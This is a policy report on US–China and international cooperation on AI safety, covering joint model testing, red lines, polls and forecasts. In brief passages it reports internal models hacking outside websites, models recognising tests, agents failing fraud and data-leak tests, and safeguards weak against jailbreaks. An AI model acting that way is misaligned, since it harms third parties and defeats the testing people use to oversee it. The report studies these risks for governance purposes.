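The network of safety institutes that leaders had proposed in Seoul began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) named ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. All except Kenya had signed the Seoul leaders' text.

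China has never joined the network, and it had no single institute to represent it until February 2025, when Chinese organisations launched the China AI Development and Safety Research Network. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two agencies with direct government ties, according to China Focus.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024, using Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. On school maths problems, the American team measured 96.4% accuracy and the Singaporean team 89.9%. The teams compared their code and found they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its answers differently. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2%. On a reading test, the results ranged from 73.3 in Britain to 82.7 in the United States, where the team had given the model more detailed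 instructions, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

These were easy tests of an ordinary model, but the differences would matter in an agreement. If a treaty had set a limit of 80 on the reading test, the same model would have broken the limit when tested in Washington but not when tested in London, even though both teams acted honestly.

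Singapore led the second exercise, which UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* dates to February 2025. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, though within about 10–15% of the English results. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round them.

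The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the fraud and leak tests, the larger model behaved acceptably in about 46% of tasks and the smaller one in about 23%. These figures exaggerate the danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or using its tools incorrectly. The AI models that graded the agents were also unreliable, disagreeing with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and language.

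By July 2025, the United States had reduced its role in the network but had not left it. The American institute did not take part in the second or third exercise, although the cybersecurity team used test code the institute had written. According to Australia's Department of Industry (2025), the institute also sent representatives to the network's meeting that July.

Membership also gives some institutes much more control than others. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya contributed new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record of its staff running a model in any of the three exercises. The same is true of Canada, so national income can't be the whole explanation. Either country may also have preferred its role. But if governments ever use such tests to check compliance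 with an agreement, a country that can't run them will have to rely on another country's results.

In December 2025, the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became coordinator of the group, which the United States had first chaired. In the founding statement, the members had promised "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". The UK government's announcement of the change, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, uses the word "safety" only in the group's old name.

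The network continued its technical work and, by its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, had finished its first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and keep records. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still lists the United States as a member and describes the guidance as building on an American document. The guidance addresses the problem that the first joint test exposed but places no duties on governments or developers.

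### New names in London and Washington

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, stayed in the same department and kept studying how people might lose control of AI. It says it has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year.

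The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, according to NIST (2025). SSTI, an American non-profit that follows science policy, reported that CAISI would be industry's main government contact for testing and would make voluntary agreements with developers.

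The institute has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, probably because of President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026 on "super intelligence". NASA is changing its own wording because of that order, according to its page *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024, updated November 2026).

The American institute still tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. But according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate also includes assessing "adversary" systems, opposing burdensome foreign regulation and ensuring American dominance of international standards. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed tracking competition with China among the institute's priorities. The institute has published assessments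 of several models from DeepSeek and Z.ai.

The institute's budget did not shrink after "safety" was dropped from its name. NIST (2026) planned to raise its funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year, mainly to promote American AI against foreign competitors. IFP, an American think tank, had estimated that even a limited version of the institute would need $26 million a year. More money may not solve the institute's staffing problem. According to FedScoop, Kratsios told Congress that it was hard to hire experts who could earn far more in the private sector.

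The American institute's practical work also shows a good deal of continuity. It tested OpenAI's o1 model with the British institute before the model's release in 2024, and NIST lists another joint exercise with Britain in 2026. The American institute has also drafted guidance on measuring "uplift", or how much a model increases what a person can do. NIST opened the draft for comment in November 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*). Such expertise would be useful in talks with China, but Chinese officials have good reason to distrust tests from an institute that is also charged with helping American companies win.

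### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report. Each participating government names one member of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, but a team of independent researchers decides what to write.

The United States and China were among the 30 countries that took part in the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report in May 2024 (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). The European Union and the United Nations also took part. The first full edition, published in January 2025, kept this arrangement and drew on 96 experts. More than 100 contributed to the second, published in February 2026. TIME reported that China backed the second edition but the United States declined to. About two weeks later, the United States did endorse the vaguer New Delhi declaration.

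The 2026 edition found that AI was improving fastest in mathematics, coding and unsupervised work, though it still failed at some simple tasks. Several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. Models had also become better at recognising tests, which made it harder to judge before release how they would behave afterwards. Most developers' risk management remained voluntary.

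The UN Scientific Panel reached similar conclusions five months later. This is not independent confirmation, because Bengio helped lead both groups and they drew on much of the same research.

### What Chinese and Western scientists have endorsed

The firmest joint positions on AI's dangers come from scientists acting in a personal capacity. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the non-profit Safe AI Forum organises, have brought together leading Chinese and Western researchers since October 2023. At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed that no AI system should:

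- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of these lines.

These are limits on what AI may do, and neither the SI Dialogue nor any summit declaration contains such limits. A later meeting in Venice addressed ways to verify compliance, and one in Shanghai addressed deception by AI.

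The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities followed a conference that Singapore's government hosted in April 2025. It has 88 signatories from 11 countries, including China and the United States. They agreed on three areas of research: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and monitoring and controlling them after release. Such an agenda is easier to sign than a red line because it places no limits on developers.

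### More joint papers can mean a smaller share

Counts of scientific papers give a broader picture than statements by a few dozen prominent people. Researchers usually count papers with at least one author at an institution in each country. On that basis, Stanford's AI Index for 2023 found that US-China AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, and that their total was two and a half times that of the next pair, China and Britain. But the number of joint US-China papers grew by only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, the slowest rate in the period.

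Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 in the Web of Science, a database of academic papers. They mapped which countries' researchers wrote together and divided the period into four phases. Collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, and a phase of "strategic bifurcation" began in 2022. The change came before Trump's second term, in the year of the first broad chip controls.

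AI safety makes up a small part of this research. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American safety researchers and kept that position. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. The study leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so it doesn't cover the period after the Bletchley summit.

People can draw opposite conclusions from the same papers, depending on whether they count joint papers or measure their share of the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American and Chinese researchers each publish 10,000 AI papers in one year and write 1,500 of them together. Some years later the Americans publish 20,000 and the Chinese 40,000, with 2,000 joint papers. The number of joint papers has risen by a third, but their share has fallen from 15% to 10% of American papers and from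 15% to 5% of Chinese ones.

The total number of US-China collaborations better shows how many researchers know someone in the other country, while their share of each country's research better shows how much that research depends on the other country. A falling share may only mean that China trained many more AI researchers, who, like American researchers, mostly work with people in their own country.

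Neither measure shows much about the purpose of the work. A paper on recognising faces counts as much as one on controlling dangerous models, and a paper by a single researcher with posts in both countries can count as a collaboration. Papers also appear a year or more after the work begins, so both measures are slow to reflect political changes. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* describes universities in both countries finding it harder to keep up contacts without coming under suspicion, which would reduce the number of future papers rather than current ones.

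### Did research cooperation intensify?

Yaqi Li argues in a China Focus essay that research cooperation has intensified. Li thinks it survived the breakdown in policy cooperation because private foundations pay for it, both countries face the same technical risks, and the researchers already know one another. Climate cooperation, by contrast, relied on political leaders and shrank when they withdrew.

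Li's best example is the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, which began in October 2019 and has continued for 12 rounds despite a pandemic and two changes of American president. In August 2024 its participants published a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms, which they updated in January 2026. This is good evidence that research contacts lasted, but the evidence that they intensified is much weaker. The International Dialogues held three meetings in the 15 months before Trump returned to office and two in the roughly 14 months between his return and Li's essay. The launch of China's safety research network, another of Li's examples, was a domestic step and did not by itself create any joint research.

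The co-authorship data are also more consistent with cooperation surviving than growing. Zhang and colleagues found that countries' research was diverging from 2022, but they studied AI as a whole, and governance research could have moved the other way. A fair test would count joint US-China papers on AI safety and governance before and after January 2025. Even Bucknall and colleagues' paper on cooperation between rivals has 22 authors, none of them at a Chinese institution.

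Li was too pessimistic in writing that the governments might not create a framework for AI cooperation under this administration. They have since agreed on the SI Dialogue.

### Which subjects rivals can share

Governments have reason to be wary of joint AI safety research because it can also make AI more capable. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to an army. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks: the research could advance AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They assess four areas of research for these risks.

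| Area | Example | Main concern | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used for training | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or a partner plants a backdoor | Better |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments shape standards to favour their own companies | Better |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner uses it to build stronger models | Harder |
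| Evaluation | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Test methods reveal secrets or ways to improve a model | Harder |

Verification suits cooperation because it can confirm a claim without revealing much else. For example, an inspector can check that a company used no more computing power than it declared without seeing the model. Developing verification tools in the open and rewarding people who find flaws would make it harder to hide a backdoor in them. Protocols also suit cooperation because they consist mostly of what both sides already know.

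Cooperation on evaluation is harder because the techniques testers use to get the best performance out of a model can also help its developers improve it. The difficulty depends on what is being tested. American and Chinese teams could compare how often models invent facts in English and Chinese without sharing anything secret. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected under the SI Dialogue could begin with how to record and compare results, with weapons-related tests left until later.

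These ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements, and the paper does not compare them with the benefits of each kind of research. The history it cites does show that rivals can share safety technology selectively. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

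### From expert contact to government agreement

There is little direct evidence that unofficial dialogues have produced an agreement on AI between the United States and China. Often, governments have instead prompted the experts' work. At the Bletchley summit they asked for the International AI Safety Report, and at the Seoul summit they proposed the network of institutes. Experts then did the work.

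In a few cases, the timing suggests that expert dialogue may have influenced governments. Two months after the Beijing red lines, ministers in Seoul expressed concern about AI that deceives people or copies itself. But several companies and researchers had already raised those dangers, and China did not sign the ministers' statement. Tsinghua's security centre, CISS, introduces its *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) by citing the presidents' agreement of May 2026 and its own long dialogue with Brookings. This shows that the experts were talking before the presidents agreed, but not that their talks caused the agreement.

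The glossary suggests that the connection is weak, since eight months after its latest update the two governments announced a dialogue without publicly agreeing on what to call the technology. Experts have had more visible influence when they entered government. Jade Leung, for instance, moved from AI governance research at Oxford to OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of the British institute. But that is influence on the British government, which is not the one that has to reach an agreement with China.

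A Cold War case shows how scientists can help governments reach an agreement. In 1986 an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences placed earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site, which showed that the Soviet authorities would accept American monitoring equipment on their territory. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1990 they brought into force a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit the size of underground tests. The scientists helped by showing that monitoring was practical, at a time when both leaders wanted an agreement. The equivalent for AI would be American and Chinese engineers jointly measuring how much computing power a working data centre uses to train a model.

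## Public opinion, expert judgement and forecasts

American and Soviet scientists could help with nuclear monitoring because both leaders wanted an agreement. Whether Trump and Xi will want limits on AI depends partly on pressure from the public, AI companies and their own advisers. Polls show wide support for rules on AI but weaker support for making those rules international, especially in the United States and China, which would both have to agree to them.

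### A small preference for international rules

One of the largest surveys, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including China. About three quarters expected international laws to govern AI, and about 70% expected national governments to regulate it. Respondents could support both, so the results are little guide to which they would choose if the two conflicted.

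For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each country. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from harm or to promote innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied at either the national or the international level. The researchers varied these features at random to estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

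Safety had the largest effect on people's choices. Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that aimed at safety than one that aimed at innovation. They were only about three points more likely to choose an international proposal than a national one. This implies that when one proposal was international and the other national, roughly 53% chose the international one and 47% the national one.

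Respondents in five of the seven countries preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg note that people's views on trade and the environment also tend to reflect their country's competitive position. If that explains the result, people in the leading AI countries may worry that their countries would lose their lead under international rules.

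The Chinese result needs some care because the 2,036 respondents came from a commercial survey panel, and some may have hesitated to say they preferred another authority to their own government. "International level" could also mean a UN body, a technical standard or a treaty with the United States, and people may feel differently about each. Respondents who preferred national rules did not necessarily reject international ones. Across the whole sample, even the less popular options scored above the midpoint on a scale from strong opposition to strong support.

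An older survey, the Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, reports that 43% of students at elite Chinese universities opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months on developing large AI systems, while 35% supported it. In an earlier YouGov poll, around 60% of Americans supported a pause. Students at elite universities are not typical of China, but many future officials and engineers will come from among them.

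People can also like AI and still want rules for it. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. This result doesn't show whether those people would support a treaty.

### How the wording changes the answer

In September 2026, either about half or about three quarters of Americans wanted to slow or stop AI, depending on the poll. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Of those polled, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. A Politico poll in the United States, Canada and four European countries asked people to choose between slowing AI to reduce its risks and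 building stronger models for their benefits. In each country, 45% to 51% wanted to slow down and 31% to 40% wanted stronger models, according to Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству* (2026).

The two polls used different samples, so wording may not explain the whole gap. But support for restraint is usually lower when a question mentions what people would give up.

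Poll results also depend on which alternatives respondents are offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an American research group, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that they preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. Support for regulation in the first comparison therefore doesn't imply support for a ban. A CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

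Survey results also conflict on whether Americans prefer international bodies for governing AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults. Respondents rated American dominance in AI as very important and strongly disliked the idea of Chinese dominance, yet they preferred multinational bodies and public-private partnerships to other ways of governing AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found no such preference among Americans.

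| Poll | What Americans had to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | What should American AI companies do about pace? (four options) | 30% stop for now, 47% slow down |
| Politico, via Vesti.az, September 2026 | Slow AI to limit risks, or build stronger models for their benefits? | 45–51% slow down (range for six countries) |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful systems? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
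| Sargent and colleagues, 2026 | Which kind of body should govern AI? | Multinational and public-private bodies preferred |
| Lundgren and Tallberg, December 2025 | Which of two proposals, national or international? | No clear preference |

None of these questions describes a deal that the American and Chinese governments might negotiate. A better question would be whether people would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres, and American inspectors in Chinese ones, in return for limits on both countries' AI. Support would probably be lower than for "international rules", but the answers would better indicate whether such a treaty could keep public support once it was debated.

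### Why popular rules may go nowhere

Public support can have little effect on government policy, as the dispute over autonomous weapons shows. In summer 2025 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 American adults and found that majorities of Republicans and Democrats favoured an international treaty to ban these weapons. About four months later, the United States voted against the UN resolution on them.

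A politician has little reason to act on an opinion that decides few votes. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but they had little confidence in either party to manage it, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). If voters trust neither party on AI, neither gains much by promising to regulate it. But the companies that would be regulated care a great deal and can pay for lobbyists.

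Voters are also divided over whether to reduce risk or keep up with other countries, the trade-off that matters most for a treaty. In the Politico poll, 44% of Trump's voters wanted to slow AI down, while 40% said the United States must not fall behind other countries even if that meant more risk. A president could therefore find support among them for either making or refusing a deal with China.

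Public opinion affects the government differently in China, because the public can't vote it out. Chinese leaders still watch for public anger, but there is no sign of popular demand for an AI treaty that they would need to satisfy. The polls suggest that an agreement would be fairly easy to defend in the United States and most of the other countries surveyed, but they give much less reason to think that voters will force any government to make one.

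### Employees and company leaders ask for a slower pace

Pressure from inside the industry is harder for the US government to dismiss because it comes from people who build the models. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They used that term for work in which AI systems do much of the research needed to build their successors. The request was fairly modest, since governments could develop such tools long before agreeing to use them.

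The letter came in July. According to the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that month that internal models had hacked other organisations' websites. Both companies paused training on their new models, then largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards. Anthropic said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and OpenAI's chief scientist also wrote in favour of coordinating to slow down.

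In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI repeated their calls for the United States to coordinate with China on slowing AI development, according to Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*. They did so after a former Anthropic researcher warned in a widely read post that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Altman suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also backed the September call, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

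Both governments rejected the idea within days. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day, China's foreign ministry said that "fear-mongering" in the United States would hamper efforts to govern AI.

The leaders' calls are good evidence that people close to the technology are worried, but the companies also have their own interests. A slowdown would protect whoever is ahead when it begins, and rules that large companies can afford may shut out smaller ones. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Ordinary employees have less to gain from protecting their employers' position, although many own shares.

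### Whether China would follow

The usual objection to slowing AI development is that China would not slow down too. If American companies held back alone, Chinese companies would catch up, and the world might end up with equally dangerous models from developers the US government has no authority over. This is a serious objection to a long pause by one country.

This objection is weaker against what most of the callers want, which is for the United States and China to slow down together and be able to check on each other. Under such an agreement, American companies would not have to trust China, and they could speed up again if it cheated. The main difficulty would then be verification, so the tools for pacing AI that the employees requested are a sensible place to start.

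The United States might also be able to delay briefly on its own without losing its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei opposed a general pause but proposed that American companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average in Epoch AI's data, so one such wait would not erase the lead. Several in a row could, especially if AI-assisted research makes each month more valuable.

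Campaigners also argue that China is more willing to cooperate than the objection assumes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, collected statements by Chinese officials and scientists in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). One is Premier Li Qiang's call in July 2025 for a global framework for governing AI "as soon as possible". But Li did not offer to slow down Chinese companies. China can support a global framework for years, as it has at the UN, without accepting any limit on how fast it develops AI.

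The reaction in China to September's calls was discouraging. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) reported Chinese experts as saying that Americans who wanted to slow AI and those who didn't were both trying to contain China. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, was relaying the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, so this is closer to an official line than a survey of expert opinion. The suspicion is still understandable after four years of chip controls, and a freeze at current levels would keep American companies ahead. China would have more reason to accept limits that let it catch up to an agreed level.

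### Chatham House's case for waiting on a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argued in March 2026 that "binding, enforceable coordination" on many aspects of AI is close to impossible for now. They describe this as a problem of incentives, which better summits can't fix. The United States can regulate its own companies at any time and sees no reason to do so through a treaty. China can't accept inspections that expose its companies' model weights and training methods. Other countries want access to AI and investment more than strict rules, and regulators lack the staff and computing power to check what developers tell them.

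Two of these barriers look lower than the paper suggests. American law can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a dangerous model, so Washington does have something to gain from an agreement. Checks on computing power might also avoid exposing the model, although nobody has yet shown that they work between rivals.

Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to overcome the barriers by making the consequences of inaction unacceptable. They examine three past crises to find out when this happens.

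The paper's strongest example is the 2008 financial crisis, when banks failed in all the major economies at about the same time. Governments responded by creating the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. The paper attributes this response to four conditions: the crisis harmed all the main powers, experts understood the cause, institutions already existed, and central banks and finance ministries had the authority to act quickly.

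But governments had an easier problem in 2008 than they would have with AI. Regulators already had legal power over banks, and they had been negotiating international capital rules since the 1980s. No country hoped to gain a decisive military advantage by letting its banks take more risks. Countries also adopted Basel III through their own laws, sometimes late or with changes, rather than by treaty. So even the most successful of the three cases did not produce the kind of binding international agreement that the paper describes as nearly impossible for AI.

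WannaCry, malicious software used to lock people's files and demand payment, fits the argument poorly. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the attack produced "minimal international governance". They say it helped clarify which targets states should leave alone, but a UN expert group had already developed those norms by 2015.

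The paper acknowledges COVID-19 as a counterexample. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of the true total range from 19 million to 36 million. Yet governments blamed one another and competed for vaccines. The World Health Assembly didn't adopt a pandemic agreement until 2025, and according to the paper, its most important provisions are missing or non-binding.

Of the three crises, one led to substantial international rules, one changed mainly domestic policy, and one, COVID-19, made cooperation worse in some respects. Three cases are too few to estimate how often crises help cooperation, but they suggest that an AI disaster could easily have effects like those of COVID-19. If a Chinese open model helped someone attack American hospitals, most of the harm would fall on the United States, the cause might be disputed, and each government would have somebody to blame.

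Chernobyl, which the paper mentions only briefly, may be a better precedent. Five months after the reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. Both superpowers signed it, even though the accident was known to have happened at a Soviet reactor. An accident may therefore not need to harm all the major powers equally for them to cooperate. It probably helped that the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and that Soviet leaders were by then seeking better relations with the West.

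Some agreements also come without a disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how American officials had a fully drafted amendment on a group of greenhouse gases years before governments adopted it in Kigali in 2016. They sensibly use this case to argue for preparing treaty texts in advance. It also shows that political conditions can change without a crisis, for example when there are cheaper alternatives to the thing governments want to restrict.

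### Does the SI Dialogue refute the Chatham House paper?

The paper also said that competition between the two powers had brought discussions on global AI governance "to a standstill". Taken literally, this was wrong when the paper appeared, because the UN had appointed its scientific panel a month earlier and 89 countries had just endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It was a fair description of official US-China talks, which had not taken place for almost two years but resumed in September 2026.

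The paper's main claim still holds, because the SI Dialogue is neither binding nor enforceable. Wilkinson and colleagues had also allowed for limited coordination in narrow areas. They recommended that governments set up emergency lines like the Cold War "red phones" before a crisis, and the incident channel is an attempt to do that. They also correctly expected political attention to AI to grow within two years, though it took only about six months.

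The dialogue does undermine a stronger version of the argument, that nothing useful can happen until after a disaster. The two governments returned to talks because they feared what new models could do to computer security, before any attack had caused damage on the scale of the paper's scenarios. Their return does not show whether such fears could also produce enforceable limits.

The claim that a binding AI agreement will require a crisis will be hard to test unless its supporters define a crisis in advance. Incidents involving frontier AI already occur, and after an agreement someone could cite one of them as the crisis that made it possible. A fair test would set a threshold now, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A binding agreement reached without an incident of that size would then count against the claim.

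### The Bennett School's case that cooperation is spreading

Turobov, of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, thinks that people who watch only Washington and Beijing miss most of what is happening. His project analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO, the African Union and the South-East Asian group ASEAN. The researchers found that these bodies had similar priorities, such as accountability for decisions made by algorithms, data protection, cybersecurity and help for workers, although they had expected the bodies to be diverging.

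Turobov uses "functional equivalence" to mean that different rules can serve the same purpose. His example is transparency. APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, relies on officials to approve uses of AI, while ASEAN wants organisations to tell people when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local cultures, and the G20 relies on shared principles. Governments that accept one another's methods don't need to negotiate a single rule.

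He also expects this kind of convergence to last, because each body set its priorities in response to similar problems. A change of government can end a negotiated deal, but it doesn't remove problems such as floods and disease. He argues that bodies that host discussions also gain influence, because early principles become the starting point for later ones. The OECD's non-binding 2019 principles support this point, since other governments and the G20 later drew on them.

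There is better evidence that organisations are converging in what they write than in what they do. Turobov says that all four approaches let people examine and challenge decisions by AI, but showing this would require evidence about whether people in those countries can do so. The shared priorities also leave out limits on frontier developers, so many countries could agree on how a hospital should use AI without affecting what OpenAI or DeepSeek trains.

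The G20 is an early test of Turobov's claim that such arrangements survive political change. He praised its members for insulating their work on AI from geopolitical tension. Within five months the United States, as host of the December summit, had asked the group not to govern AI. Other forums may continue the work, as he would predict, but the loss of the G20, which includes the United States, China and most of the other large economies, would be substantial.

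Turobov and the Chatham House researchers disagree less than they seem to, and they can both be right. Turobov is mostly describing the spread of shared aims for the everyday use of AI, while the Chatham House researchers are describing the absence of enforceable limits on the most advanced systems. Their paper is more relevant to the chance of a meaningful agreement on frontier AI.

### Forecasts of what Trump and Xi would agree

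Three predictions were published shortly before the Washington summit of 24 September. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) on 14 September. It noted that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda, and the article's full title adds, "Don't count them out either". The next day, Forlini reported that experts thought a slowdown agreement unlikely. In *AI Safety*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis on 21 September, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) told readers to expect "little agreement".

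All three correctly predicted that the presidents would not agree to slow AI down. "Little agreement" was also a fair forecast of how much the summit would achieve, although the new incident channel was more than the phrase might suggest. The Atlantic Council's headline also fits what happened, but it was broad enough to fit almost any result.

The forecasters deserve only modest credit, because failure was easy to predict. The two governments have discussed AI at eight known meetings since November 2023, and none produced a binding limit on AI. Someone who knew nothing about the subject and always predicted "no binding agreement" would have been right every time, but would be wrong if a meeting ever did produce one.

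Words such as "unlikely" are also hard to score, since a reader can't tell whether the forecaster meant 30% or 3%. A useful forecast needs a probability, a deadline and a resolution rule, which specifies in advance what would count as a "yes". The probability a forecaster gives for a US-China agreement on AI depends largely on which rule is used.

| Possible rule for a "yes" | Answer in early December 2026 |
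|---|---|
| Both governments announce official talks on AI | Yes |
| A direct line for AI incidents is working | Unclear, since they have agreed on one but published no thresholds |
| Both publish the same limit on military AI, beyond nuclear launch decisions | No, since only the United States has described one |
| Both accept a binding limit on frontier developers that the other can check | No |

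A forecaster could therefore report a very high or a very low chance of "a US-China AI agreement" without getting any facts wrong. The last rule comes closest to requiring a meaningful agreement.

The September summit should have raised estimates for that last rule, but not by much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster had given such an agreement a 10% chance by 2030. If the two governments were heading for an agreement, there would be a 90% chance that they had opened talks by now, and if they were not, a 45% chance. News of the dialogue would then double the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises the probability to about 18%. If the November exchange never took place, the estimate should fall again, because a dialogue that misses its first deadline looks more like the one that lapsed after Geneva in 2024.

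Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Fudan University set a more practical test, asking whether the two countries could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation and risk management, and whether later presidential meetings would confirm and extend that progress. The presidents have since met twice and added the incident channel, so they have made some progress by this standard. The channel will count as risk management once officials use it to report a real incident.
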